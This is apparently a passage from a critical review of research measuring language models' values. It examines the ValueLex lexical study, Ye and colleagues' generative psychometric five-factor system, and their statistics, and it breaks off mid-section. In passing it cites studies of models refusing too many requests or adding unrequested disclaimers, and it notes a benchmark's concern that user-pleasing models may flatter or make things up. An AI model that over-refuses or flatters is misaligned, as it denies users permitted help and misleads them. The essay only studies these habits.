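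The wording of the prompts may explain some of the omissions. Eight of the 15 prompts address the respondent as a language model, for example by asking which virtues it would value most "as an LLM" (large language model). Four others ask what guides its responses or its "operational framework". Only three do neither. A nurse asked which values guide her as a nurse would probably mention patient safety and not her children, however much she loves them. Comparing the answers to the three neutral prompts with the rest would show how much of the emphasis on accuracy and helpfulness came from the questions.

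### What pretrained models named

Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with pretrained models, which made up 183 respondents and produced 11,652 words, 564 of them distinct. That is nearly three times as many distinct words as in the main list, from about a quarter as many words in total. A smaller sample would normally contain fewer distinct words, so comparing the two counts understates the difference in variety.

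The words also differed. They included "religion", "family", "leisure", "money", "marriage" and "power". In one example, a pretrained LLaMA model listed family, happiness, work, money, health, faith and friends among its values. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect.

The pretrained models' words formed four dimensions that correspond to Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Biedma and colleagues conclude that pretrained models learn human values from their training text, and that later training moves them towards what people expect of an assistant.

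This is plausible, but the training may also have changed whom the answers describe. Most texts that list someone's values are about a human, so a pretrained model will tend to answer as one. When Biedma and colleagues prompted a pretrained LLaMA 2 model with "I...", it continued as a person wondering whether to upgrade their computer's memory. An assistant has learned to answer as an AI system. "Family" may therefore have disappeared from the lists because an AI system has no family, while the model's representation of what humans value stayed much the same.

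The match with Schwartz also calls for some caution. If GPT-4 named these groups too, its training data very likely included Schwartz's theory, and it could easily have labelled a group containing "religion" and "family" as "conservation". The example words do support the names, since "power" and "money" clearly belong under self-enhancement. But some of the variety may be noise, as the list includes "cherish", which is hardly a value.

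The 32 models included pretrained and chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Baichuan, a Chinese model, in two sizes each. The pooled comparison also reflects differences between developers, but the two versions of a model share most of their training. Comparing their words would therefore have made it much easier to isolate the effect of assistant training.

### The sentence-completion test

The word lists show which values models name, but not how strongly each model favours them. To measure this, Biedma and colleagues adapted a test that the psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1950. People taking it complete sentences such as "My greatest fear..." and, in theory, reveal concerns they would not mention if asked directly. Pretrained models can also complete these sentences.

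Biedma and colleagues adapted Rotter's 40 sentence beginnings into a set of 50, including some suited to a model, such as "My data..." and "Other LLMs...". GPT-4 scored the completions for each value dimension, from 0 (conflicts with the value) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (expresses the value). The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over all sentences, sampling settings and repetitions.

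They also scored a small set of completions by hand and compared the results using quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the squared difference between two scores, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Kappa was 0.8, so GPT-4 and the human scorers disagreed a fifth as much as they would by chance. This is good agreement about what the completions express, but it does not show that a model that praises fairness when completing a sentence will treat people fairly.

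Some of the sentence beginnings, such as "Being transparent...", "Feeling empathy..." and "Patriotism is...", also suggest the answer, because they refer to values on the ValueLex word list. Using them is not very different from asking models directly whether they approve of those values.

The main findings were:

- All the models leaned towards Competence, especially the self-competent part.
- Pretrained models scored close to neutral, instruction-tuned models slightly higher on every subdimension, and aligned models higher still.
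- Larger models put more weight on Competence and slightly less on the other dimensions.
- GPT-4 scored low on Character, even though GPT-4 was also the judge.

The pretrained models' neutral scores can be consistent with the rich list of human values they produced earlier, because the scores are averages. A model that writes as a priest in one completion and a computer hobbyist in the next will express many values, but they will average out. Completions that express no value, like the one about computer memory, also pull the average towards neutral.

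The evidence on model size is weak. The list gives no size for 11 of the 32 models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral's largest model. The models also differed in developer and training data, so something other than size may have caused the difference.

### Direct questions and missing values

Ye and colleagues, who built a rival system a year later, object to ValueLex partly because it relies on direct questions. People tend to claim values that others will approve of, and may not recognise some of their own values until a situation brings them out. Ye and colleagues think models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable too, and prefer to infer values from the advice models give.

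For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too many requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered them 30 times. The answers formed five factors, all with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-reports. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. Self-descriptions can therefore form reliable factors and still barely predict behaviour, so ValueLex's three orderly dimensions are no evidence that models act on them. However, Contreras studied habits rather than values, and a model might value brevity but still write at length.

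People's stated values are also an imperfect guide to their choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values with choices in everyday scenarios. The correlation between the two was 0.3 in models and 0.4 in people. If relying on direct questions disqualifies ValueLex, it also counts against the human studies in which people rated their own values.

Ye and colleagues also found no words in the ValueLex data for three of Schwartz's values: achievement, self-direction and hedonism. They counted a value as present only if some word's embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.53 with the value's. This test may be too strict for self-direction, because the ValueLex list includes "freedom" and "creativity", and Schwartz's definition of self-direction mentions independence and creating. Achievement is less clear. Schwartz defines it as personal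 success through demonstrating competence, and the ValueLex words "accuracy" and "efficiency" are about competence but not personal success.

The absence of hedonism is the most convincing, since models that answer as assistants plausibly would not claim to seek pleasure. Ye and colleagues did find hedonism with indirect questions, but their examples, which include the belief that art should bring joy rather than financial stress and thinking about enjoyment when choosing a new city, concern what would be good for a human user. The two methods may disagree because one measures the goals a model claims for itself and the other measures what it recommends to people.

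### Words in the same list

ValueLex grouped words partly by how often they occurred together. Ye and colleagues object that this is not the same as a correlation between how strongly respondents endorse two values. An invented example shows that they are right. Suppose that, out of 100 lists, 40 contain "honesty", another 40 contain "truthfulness", and none contain both, because a good list avoids repeating itself. The correlation between the two words is then

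(0 - 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.6) = -0.67

The words look like opposites. If the same models had rated both words, the correlation would almost certainly have been positive.

ValueLex's clustering step would group the two words together again because their embeddings are similar. This corrects the mistake, but it relies on the words' meanings, so it is hard to tell how much the three dimensions describe the models and how much they describe the vocabulary.

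Ye and colleagues tested the objection by assigning each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's ten values and calculating how often words for different values occurred together. Words for power and achievement did occur together, as Schwartz's circle would suggest, but the other results mostly contradicted it. For example, hedonism and stimulation are neighbours on the circle, but words for them rarely occurred with each other or with words for any other value, probably because models rarely name either.

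This test is weaker than the argument behind it. It had to assign every word to a value, so some words counted towards achievement even though Ye and colleagues had found none close enough to it. And if models have a different value structure from humans, as Biedma and colleagues believe, even a perfect method would not produce Schwartz's circle.

### Do sampling settings create new respondents?

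Ye and colleagues' last objection is that changing a model's sampling settings does not turn it into a different respondent. The main setting is temperature. It raises each word's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a model is choosing between three value words:

| Temperature | Honesty | Kindness | Adventure |
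|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Raising the temperature makes "adventure" more common, but never the most common answer. The other setting, top-p, only removes unlikely words. At a temperature of 1, "honesty" and "kindness" together have 90 percent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.8 would leave only those two.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) repeatedly queried 106 models and found that their answers vary, so a model's expressed values form a distribution rather than a fixed point. ValueLex's 525 respondents are therefore repeated samples from at most 32 distributions, as if a psychologist had interviewed 32 people about 16 times each and reported a sample of 525. Even 32 overstates the number of distinct models, because three of them were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

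This matters little for collecting words, since repeated sampling helps to find rare ones, but much more for the factor analysis, which requires respondents with different priorities. Ye and colleagues tried to create such differences by instructing models to answer as assistants with particular values.

### How many words were there?

Ye and colleagues reused the ValueLex data and counted 745 unique values, which they attribute to fine-tuned models. Biedma and colleagues report 197 values for aligned models and 564 for pretrained ones, a total of 761. Combining these two lists would give 745 unique values if they had 16 words in common. "Freedom" appears on both. But 16 is a small overlap for two lists of values, and the combined list would include values from pretrained models, which are not fine-tuned.

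Alternatively, 745 may be the number of different words from the fine-tuned models before Biedma and colleagues removed synonyms and words that were not values. In that case, comparing 197 with 564 is fair only if they filtered the pretrained models' words the same way. If they did not, the pretrained models may not have had the more varied vocabulary.

The totals do not show which list Ye and colleagues used. They count 5,151 values before removing duplicates, which matches neither 43,884 nor 11,652, so they probably worked from a condensed version of the data. The combined list fits the numbers better, but it would make the missing values harder to explain, because the pretrained models' words include "independence" and "leisure", which are fairly close to self-direction and hedonism.

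### Later use in a benchmark

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) adopted ValueLex under the name "LLMs' Unique Value System". Its online platform scores 33 models on ValueLex's six subdimensions, Schwartz's ten values, the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory, and six areas of safety. Several of the researchers had also worked on ValueLex, so their use of it is not an independent endorsement.

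Yao and colleagues reject self-report questionnaires because these test what a model knows about values rather than whether it acts on them. They instead generate new test situations and score what the models write in response. They still use value dimensions that came from models' descriptions of themselves. This is defensible, since a list of values can guide what to measure even if models' claims about their values are unreliable. But it leaves out any value that affects models' behaviour but that they do not mention when asked.

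According to the project's website, Value Compass, models now score higher on the user-oriented part of Competence than on the self-competent part, which had scored higher in the 2024 sentence-completion test. The project considers this a possible risk, because a model that is too strongly inclined to please users may flatter them or make things up. Newer models may be more user-oriented, or the new test may give them more opportunities to help someone. Running the old test on the new models would help distinguish between these explanations.

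## How can a value system be built from what models write?

To avoid depending on models' descriptions of themselves, Ye and colleagues relied mainly on models' answers to other questions, such as requests for advice. Their generative psycho-lexical approach (GPLA) has two passes. The first collects value words from text that models have already written. In the second, models answer new questions, another model scores the answers on each value word, and principal component analysis reduces the scores to a few factors.

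### From an answer to a list of value words

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job at a bank and open a bakery with a friend. A model replies that running a bakery could be very rewarding, but that the user should keep the job until they have six months of savings, and should agree in writing with the friend on how to split the profits.

A language model first cuts this reply into "perceptions", short statements that each express a value and make sense on their own. There might be three:

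- encouragement to start a rewarding business of one's own
- advice to keep a steady income until there are enough savings
- emphasis on a written agreement so that friends share profits fairly

The term comes from a 1940s psychological theory that people notice what matters to them. For example, someone who values pleasure will notice the recreation in the plans for a new park, while someone who values economy will notice the cost.

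The next step names the values behind each statement. For the bakery, these might be "entrepreneurship" and "personal growth" for the first statement, "financial security" and "prudence" for the second, and "fairness" and "transparency" for the third. Ye and colleagues did this with Kaleido, a model that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope*. Sorensen's team had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations written by people, then trained Kaleido, a smaller model, on the resulting 218,000 entries. Given "Gambling with my boss", Kaleido returns the values professionalism, loyalty, personal enjoyment and financial well-being.

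Sorensen and colleagues report that three annotators all approved 91 percent of GPT-4's entries, and that annotators found a value missing only 0.35 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to Kaleido, which was trained on those entries. The error probably matters little, since people who compared the two models' lists on 200 test situations preferred those from Kaleido's larger versions. The 0.35 percent figure may understate how often values are missing, because annotators who suggested none may not have thought very hard.

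Kaleido also supplies most of the words used to describe what other models wrote. For example, the model that gave advice about the bakery never used the word "prudence". In a dictionary study, the words at least come from the community whose values the researchers want to describe.

Finally, a filter compares the spelling and the embeddings of the value words and merges those that are too similar, keeping whichever occurs more often. In Ye and colleagues' illustration, "health", with 826 occurrences, gives way to "well-being", with 14,701. The word list came from four collections of text:

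| Source | What the models were responding to | Value labels | Unique values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | Advice questions based on psychological questionnaires | 37,526 | 330 |
| Generative Psychometrics for Values | Questions written to bring out values from existing lists | 62,762 | 361 |
| ValueLex | Direct requests for the model's own values | 5,151 | 745 |
| BeaverTails | Prompts from a collection for AI safety research | 21,968 | 395 |
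| All four | | 127,407 | 1,183 |

The unique values add up to more than 1,183 because some occur in several sources. Filtering left 123.

ValueLex contributed only 4 percent of the labels, but 745 of the 1,183 unique values found before filtering occur in its self-descriptions, which Ye and colleagues consider unreliable. The share is probably lower among the final 123 values, because filtering keeps the more common of two similar words.

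The first two sources matter more for the result because they supplied 79 percent of the labels. For ValueBench, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 453 characteristics from 44 psychological questionnaires and turned the questionnaire items into questions a user might ask, such as "Should I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities?" For the second source, a language model was told to write five questions for each value in four existing value systems, including Schwartz's. A model answering a question about equal rights will naturally write about equality. So how often a value occurs, and therefore whether it survives the filter, depends partly on which values psychologists had already asked about.

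The filter left in some near-synonyms, such as "equity" and "equality", "timeliness" and "punctuality", and "legality" and "law-abiding behavior". Such pairs can inflate a factor, as they do in human studies.

To check that the list was comprehensive, Ye and colleagues looked for its 123 values in 512 real conversations between people and models. Every conversation involved at least six of the values, and the average was 47.6. Schwartz's ten values were present in only 93 percent of the conversations, but a list of 123 words has an obvious advantage over a list of ten in such a test. The average is also suspiciously high. A typical chat about a business plan seems unlikely to express 47 values, so the average may reflect how readily the scoring model marks a value as relevant more than the content of the conversations.

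### Turning answers into scores

For the second pass, Ye and colleagues had a language model write one advice-seeking question for each of the 123 values. They put all the questions to 33 instruction-tuned models, from models with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each model answered every question under 21 prompts, most of them value-anchoring prompts, which tell a model to answer as an assistant that holds a stated value. Each pairing of a model with a prompt counted as one respondent, which gave 693 respondents and 85,239 answers.

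Without such prompts, models hardly differ on some values. The extended version of *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, lists the scores of 17 models under ordinary conditions. On a scale from -1 to 1, all 17 scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on achievement, which leaves little variation to correlate. Their scores on power varied much more, from -0.59 to 0.45.

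The scoring method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), comes from that earlier paper, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. It again cuts each answer into statements and then passes them to ValueLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters that the group trained to judge statements against values. For a given statement and value, ValueLlama calculates the probability that the value is relevant, and then the probabilities that the statement supports the value, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context. If the value is probably relevant and the likeliest verdict is "support" or "oppose", the score is

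score = P(support) - P(oppose)

Otherwise the statement gets no score for that value. With invented probabilities, the bakery advice might receive these scores for "adventure":

| Statement | Relevant | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a business of one's own | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Keep a steady income first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | -0.60 |
| Put the agreement in writing | 0.20 | | | none |

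The average is 0.13, so the answer slightly favours adventure. A respondent's actual score is the average of the scored statements from all 123 answers, even though only one question was written with adventure in mind.

Because irrelevant statements are excluded, the score measures how consistently a respondent favours a value when it comes up, not how often it comes up or what the respondent would give up for it. A model that mentions adventure once, with approval, can score higher than one that recommends it constantly but adds a few warnings. Psychologists come closer to measuring importance when they ask how far a value is a guiding principle in someone's life.

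### How accurate is the instrument?

Ye and colleagues tested the parts of GPV separately. Four graduate students trained in psychology checked 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from 20 blog passages. They agreed that about 90 percent of the statements expressed a value and described the author accurately, and about 88 percent made sense on their own. By their count, the model had extracted 94 percent of what it should have.

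The researchers tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values that had not been in its training data. The model correctly judged whether an item was relevant to a value in 90.0 percent of cases, and whether it supported or opposed the value in 91.5 percent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8 and 87.5 percent on these two tasks, and Kaleido scored 83.5 and 82.5 percent.

This is the basis for the later claim that ValueLlama approximates psychologists' judgements with about 90 percent accuracy. Those judgements are the questionnaires' own scoring keys. ValueLlama has to identify which value a psychologist wrote an item to measure, and whether agreeing with the item counts for or against that value. Questionnaire items are written to make this clear, unlike chatbot advice. Of the 200 items, 146 supported their value, so always answering "support" would have been right 73 percent of the time.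 In the training data, the irrelevant pairs combined items with values at random, which makes most of them easy to reject. If the test pairs were similar, the accuracy figure for relevance is also inflated.

The group then applied the whole instrument to 791 human-written blogs, using Schwartz's ten values. One test measured how stable each blogger's values were across statements. If a blogger values security, for example, most of their statements that bear on security should favour it. Of 48,888 scores for single statements, 86.6 percent pointed in the same direction as the blogger's average for that value.

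That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most statements by most people favour most values. Conformity is the only one of the ten values that the bloggers' statements usually opposed. Calculating from the paper's breakdown, someone who knew nothing about the individual and guessed "opposes" for conformity and "supports" for everything else would have been right 84.5 percent of the time. The bloggers' own averages improve on this by about two percentage points, even though those averages include the statements they are supposed to match.

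Agreement with the Personal Values Dictionary, which counts value-related words, was not much better. For the same value, the two methods correlated between 0.0004 (power) and 0.14 (achievement). With 791 blogs, a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from zero. Ye and colleagues describe the correlations as weak but mostly in the expected direction. The dictionary's own limits may partly explain this, since it correlates only modestly with questionnaires. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a writer hands some found money to a police officer. The dictionary counts "money" as a reference to power, while GPV detects benevolence, which is clearly the better reading.

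In the most favourable result, GPV's scores for the blogs showed all seven differences between men and women that earlier questionnaire research had found. Men on average put more weight on power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, and women on benevolence and universalism. The differences in the blogs were small. On benevolence, for example, women scored 0.75 and men 0.69. This suggests that GPV can detect differences between large groups. None of these tests compared the scores with what the bloggers said they valued.

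Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 17 language models and found correlations between Schwartz's values that resembled the theoretical circle. Questionnaires given to the same models produced almost entirely positive correlations, apparently because some models agree with everything. They suggest that GPV did better partly because ValueLlama has learned how values correlate and uses this to make its measurements coherent. They consider this an advantage, and it would be if the aim were to estimate one respondent's values from little evidence. But it is a serious problem for discovering how values are related in models, because some of the correlations may come from ValueLlama rather than from the models it scores.

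### The five factors

In a principal component analysis of the 693 respondents' scores on 123 values, the eigenvalues levelled off at the fifth or sixth component. Ye and colleagues kept five factors because these were highly reliable. They also removed values that did not load clearly on one factor or that lowered its reliability, which left 92 values.

| Factor | Values | Highest loadings |
|---|---|---|
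| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872, equality 0.827 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, adventure 0.798, change 0.730 |
| Rule-following | 15 | realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682, prudence 0.676 |
| Self-competence | 6 | confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460, achievement 0.455 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618, neutrality 0.522 |

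Social Responsibility contains nearly half of the remaining values, including some that are not social. Besides justice and democracy, it includes work-life balance, personal growth, knowledge and accuracy. It may be close to a general factor for the things a well-behaved assistant recommends.

Stability (-0.701), conformity (-0.671), safety (-0.653), comfort (-0.593) and tradition (-0.447) all load negatively on the risk-taking factor, so one could equally well reverse the factor and call it caution.

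The name "Rule-following" fits its factor less well. The value "rule-following" itself loads only 0.445, the second-lowest of the 15, and "legality" loads 0.484. The factor also includes realism, order, prudence, efficiency and punctuality, which are about being sensible and dependable. A respondent could score high on all five without caring much for rules. A name such as "practicality" would have led readers to expect something different from the same data.

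Some words with similar meanings fall under different factors. "Unbiased" loads 0.777 on Social Responsibility, while "objectivity" and "neutrality" belong to Rationality. If the factors reflected only similarity of meaning, we would expect all three words to fall under the same one. But "unbiased" may belong to Social Responsibility because people also use it to mean treating social groups equally.

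### How the factors relate to each other

Components are normally uncorrelated unless researchers allow them to correlate, so the correlations Ye and colleagues report are presumably between respondents' average scores on the values in each factor.

| | Social Responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | -0.10 | | | |
| Rule-following | 0.31 | -0.55 | | |
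| Self-competence | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 | |
| Rationality | 0.40 | -0.15 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Social Responsibility, Rule-following and Rationality correlate positively with one another to some extent, and all three correlate negatively with Risk-taking. The only strong correlation is the negative one between Risk-taking and Rule-following.

Ye and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that places the factors on a circle, with highly correlated factors close together. Risk-taking and Rule-following were on opposite sides, and Social Responsibility was near Rule-following. They conclude that models' values have a circular structure, as Schwartz found for humans.

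The evidence for this is thin. Five factors have only ten correlations between them, and the circular model has at least five free parameters to fit them: four positions on the circle (the first is arbitrary) and the rate at which correlations fall with distance. The paper doesn't report how well the model fit. Self-competence correlates between 0.02 and 0.28 with the other factors, so it would fit almost equally well at several places on the circle. Nobody had predicted an order for these five factors either, whereas Schwartz's theory predicted the order of its values before anyone looked at the data.

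### How the factors relate to Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues also scored the respondents on Schwartz's ten values. These are the strongest correlations:

| Factor | Strongest correlations with Schwartz's values |
|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | benevolence 0.645, universalism 0.412 |
| Risk-taking | security -0.779, conformity -0.715, self-direction 0.595, stimulation 0.584 |
| Rule-following | security 0.624, conformity 0.424 |
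| Self-competence | achievement 0.655 |
| Rationality | universalism 0.465 |

Most of this resembles Schwartz's value system. Risk-taking corresponds to his opposition between openness to change and conservation, and Self-competence is close to achievement. Some of the agreement was inevitable. For instance, "safety" and "stability" count negatively towards Risk-taking, and ValueLlama would have to be very inconsistent to score them differently from "security".

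Ye and colleagues single out Rationality because its correlations with Schwartz's values are all below 0.5. They interpret this as a difference between models and humans, consistent with models being more rational than people in many situations.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.5. Rationality correlates more strongly with universalism than Social Responsibility does, even though Social Responsibility contains equality, tolerance and environmental sustainability, which together come close to Schwartz's definition of universalism. Rationality is also the least reliable factor, and unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability. With the reported alpha of 0.722, this gives 0.465/√0.722 = 0.55, which is above the cut-off even without correcting for errors in the universalism score.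 The link makes sense, since someone who tries to be neutral between points of view will often sound tolerant.

A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in Rationality unexplained, so Schwartz's list may well lack something that matters in models' answers. The same thing may also matter to humans, but Schwartz's ten values would not show it because his questionnaire has no scale for objectivity or logic. The Austrian study of German value words found a factor called Intellectualism, and a competence factor appeared among Dutch and Spanish speakers.

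The remark that models are more rational than people is about their average level, which cannot explain a factor. The factor exists because some respondents favour objectivity and evidence more consistently than others. Researchers could test whether it is specific to models by scoring human writing on the same 123 values and checking whether the four words also form a factor there. The group already has the instrument and a collection of blogs.

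### How reliable are the factors?

All five factors have a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7, the usual threshold. Since alpha rises with the number of values in a factor, it is worth working out the average correlation between values that each alpha implies:

| Factor | Values | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | 0.957 | 0.34 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | 0.919 | 0.32 |
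| Rule-following | 15 | 0.842 | 0.26 |
| Self-competence | 6 | 0.761 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | 0.722 | 0.39 |

Rationality has the lowest alpha even though its values are the most closely related. Social Responsibility has an alpha of 0.957 mostly because it contains many values. If it had only four values with the same average correlation, its alpha would be about 0.67, below the threshold.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Ye and colleagues removed values partly to make the factors reliable. Some of the improvement may be specific to these respondents.

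Ye and colleagues report an estimate of 0.761 for Self-competence, but one version of their paper, including the appendix, gives a confidence interval of 0.346 to 0.481, which excludes that estimate. The main text of the published conference version gives 0.732 to 0.787. A standard formula for six values and 693 respondents produces the second interval, so the first is presumably a mistake.

However, the formula assumes that the 693 respondents are independent, when they are 33 models answering 21 times each. With only 33 respondents, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.87. The correct interval is narrower than this but wider than the one for 693 independent respondents, and it may extend below 0.7. Its width depends on how much the prompts change a model's priorities.

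Ye and colleagues also tested whether scores on the five factors depend on the questions. They measured 17 models twice, once with questions designed to bring out values and once with prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The correlation between each model's two sets of scores averaged 0.87. It was only 0.19 for one version of Mistral 7B, but above 0.9 for most of the others. A model that scores higher on Social Responsibility than on Risk-taking in one setting therefore usually does so in the other.

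Each of these correlations is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one for each factor. If nearly all models score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-taking, the correlations will be high even if the test does not distinguish one model from another. The test also does not show that the same values would group together again. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the factor analysis on answers to the second set of prompts and compare the loadings, as psychologists do when they compare two languages.

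## Do the five factors describe models better than Schwartz's values?

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's values in three tests, and the five factors did better in all three. The first test measured how well each system fits the correlations between value words. The other two used the systems to predict which models are safe and to set a target for training. The first test was set up in a way that favoured the five factors, and their leads in the other two were small.

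### Confirmatory factor analysis

Principal component analysis searches for groups of words, while confirmatory factor analysis checks whether groups that a researcher has already chosen can account for the correlations between the words. Each word usually belongs to one factor, and the factors may correlate. The implied correlation between two words in the same factor is the product of their loadings. For words in different factors, it is that product times the correlation between the factors.

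In the earlier example, honesty correlated 0.6 with kindness, wealth correlated 0.6 with status, and all other pairs correlated 0.1. If a researcher groups honesty with kindness and wealth with status, loadings of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.17 between the factors reproduce all six correlations. The researcher could instead group honesty with wealth and kindness with status. Then, whatever the loadings are, the honesty-kindness correlation times the wealth-status correlation should equal the honesty-status correlation times the kindness-wealth correlation. In the data, these products are 0.36 and 0.01. The model fails because the words are in the wrong groups, even though the data do have two factors.

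With many words no model fits perfectly, so researchers use indices of how bad the misfit is. Two common ones are

CFI = 1 - (χ² - df) / (χ²₀ - df₀)

RMSEA = √((χ² - df) / (df × (n - 1)))

Here χ² measures the model's misfit, df is the number of variances and correlations to be explained minus the number of adjustable parameters, and n is the number of respondents. The terms with a zero belong to a baseline model in which no words correlate. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect model, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect model and should usually be below 0.08 or 0.06. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for every parameter. It has no absolute standard, but a lower AIC is better when comparing models of the same data.

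| Value system | CFI | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 265 |
| Schwartz's four higher-order groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 340 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 324 |

None of these statistical models fits well. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave a questionnaire about learning habits to five language models and judged the fit inadequate, with CFIs between 0.71 and 0.83. However, low CFIs are common with long lists of items. Contreras's questionnaire on language models' habits also gave five factors, but the CFI was only 0.53, so he relied on showing that the factors reappeared in separate halves of the data and when he left out each developer's models in turn. Ye and colleagues could run the same checks with their 33 models.

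Ye and colleagues conclude from the table that their system fits better, but by RMSEA it fits worst. The two indices can disagree because CFI measures how much a model improves on the baseline. If the words correlate strongly, the baseline fits very poorly, and even a mediocre model improves on it a lot. Removing words with weak loadings, as Ye and colleagues did, therefore tends to raise CFI.

### Was the comparison fair to Schwartz?

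The published figures reveal how many words were in each model. Ye and colleagues also report the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which differs from AIC only in its penalty, so that

BIC - AIC = k(ln n - 2)

where k is the number of parameters. For the five factors the difference is 880, which with 693 respondents gives k = 194. That is exactly what 92 words and five factors require: two parameters for each word and one for each of the ten correlations between factors. For Schwartz's four groups the difference is 1,144, so k is 252, which matches 123 words and four factors.

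The five-factor model thus covered only 92 words, which Ye and colleagues had kept partly because each loaded clearly on one of the five factors. The model based on Schwartz's groups also covered the 31 rejected words. The models' AICs are not comparable because they were calculated from different sets of words.

The AICs themselves also look wrong. In this kind of analysis, AIC is usually twice the number of parameters plus a misfit term that cannot be negative, so 194 parameters should give at least 388, not 265. The figures would make sense if the software subtracted the misfit term instead of adding it. Treating the shortfall of 123 as the misfit gives an RMSEA of 0.12, as reported, and the same calculation for Schwartz's four groups gives the reported 0.10. If so, a worse fit lowers the AIC, and the five factors had the best AIC only because they had fewer words.

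A more basic problem is that an embedding model assigned every word to the Schwartz value it most resembled in meaning, including words such as "punctuality" and "logic" that have no obvious place in Schwartz's list. As with honesty and wealth above, a bad assignment can make the theory fail even if the theory is sound.

The result for the ten values suggests that something went wrong in assigning the words to values or in fitting the model. Schwartz's four groups are combinations of the ten values, and a ten-factor model can reproduce a four-factor one if the factors within each group correlate perfectly. The ten values should therefore fit at least as well as the four groups, provided that each word's value belongs to the group the word was assigned to. But the CFI drops from 0.56 for the four groups to 0.23 for the ten values. Perhaps the embedding model sorted some words inconsistently,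 for example by putting a word under "achievement" in one sorting and under "openness to change", a group that doesn't include achievement, in the other.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that the same scoring method had earlier largely reproduced Schwartz's circle, so his structure may fit models' answers better than these figures indicate. A fairer test would use the same words for both systems and have psychologists assign them to Schwartz's values, leaving out any that fit none of them.

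### The held-out half

Ye and colleagues built their five-factor model on half of the data and tested it on the other half, while they fitted Schwartz's models to all of it. Holding data back was the right way to test the five factors because they came from the data, though it may seem like a handicap. Schwartz's models didn't need this precaution because their groups did not come from these data.

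The held-out half was less independent than it sounds, though. Unless the researchers split the data by model, most of the 33 models had answers in both halves. The number of parameters also matches the published list of 92 values. If Ye and colleagues chose that list using all the answers, they used the held-out half both to choose the words and to test them.

Half of 693 is about 346, too few for the rule of thumb they followed, at least five respondents per word. They therefore bootstrapped the data, drawing rows at random and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same row could appear several times. They probably enlarged both halves, because the parameter counts above come out right only if the held-out half also counted as 693 rows. Drawing 693 times from 346 rows yields about 300 different rows, many of them repeated.

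Bootstrapping is useful for estimating how much a result varies across many resampled datasets, but a single enlarged sample contains no information that was not in the original. Enlarging the sample may even have made the five factors appear to fit worse, because RMSEA includes an allowance for chance that shrinks as n grows. Counting 346 respondents as 693 is enough to raise RMSEA from 0.11 to 0.12.

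### Predicting which models are safe

For the second test, Ye and colleagues used SALAD-Bench, a collection of prompts that try to get models to write something harmful. They scored the models' answers on each value system and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models is safer. The classifier multiplies each of a model's value scores by a weight and adds up the results to get s. The probability that model A is safer than model B is then

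P = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

A one-point lead means a probability of 73 percent, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. The classifier picked the safer model in 87 percent of cases (±9) with the five factors, 81 percent (±15) with Schwartz's four groups, and 74 percent (±16) with the ten values.

The five factors' six-point lead over the four groups is smaller than either margin. The five factors could still have scored higher consistently on the same splits of the data, but the paper doesn't give those comparisons. It lists safety scores for only 17 models, so the test sets were probably small.

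A small sample would also explain why the ten values did worse than the four groups, even though the ten values contain more detail. A classifier that learns ten weights from a few models will easily fit chance patterns. With enough models, the ten values may predict safety better than the five factors.

The weights themselves are fairly sensible:

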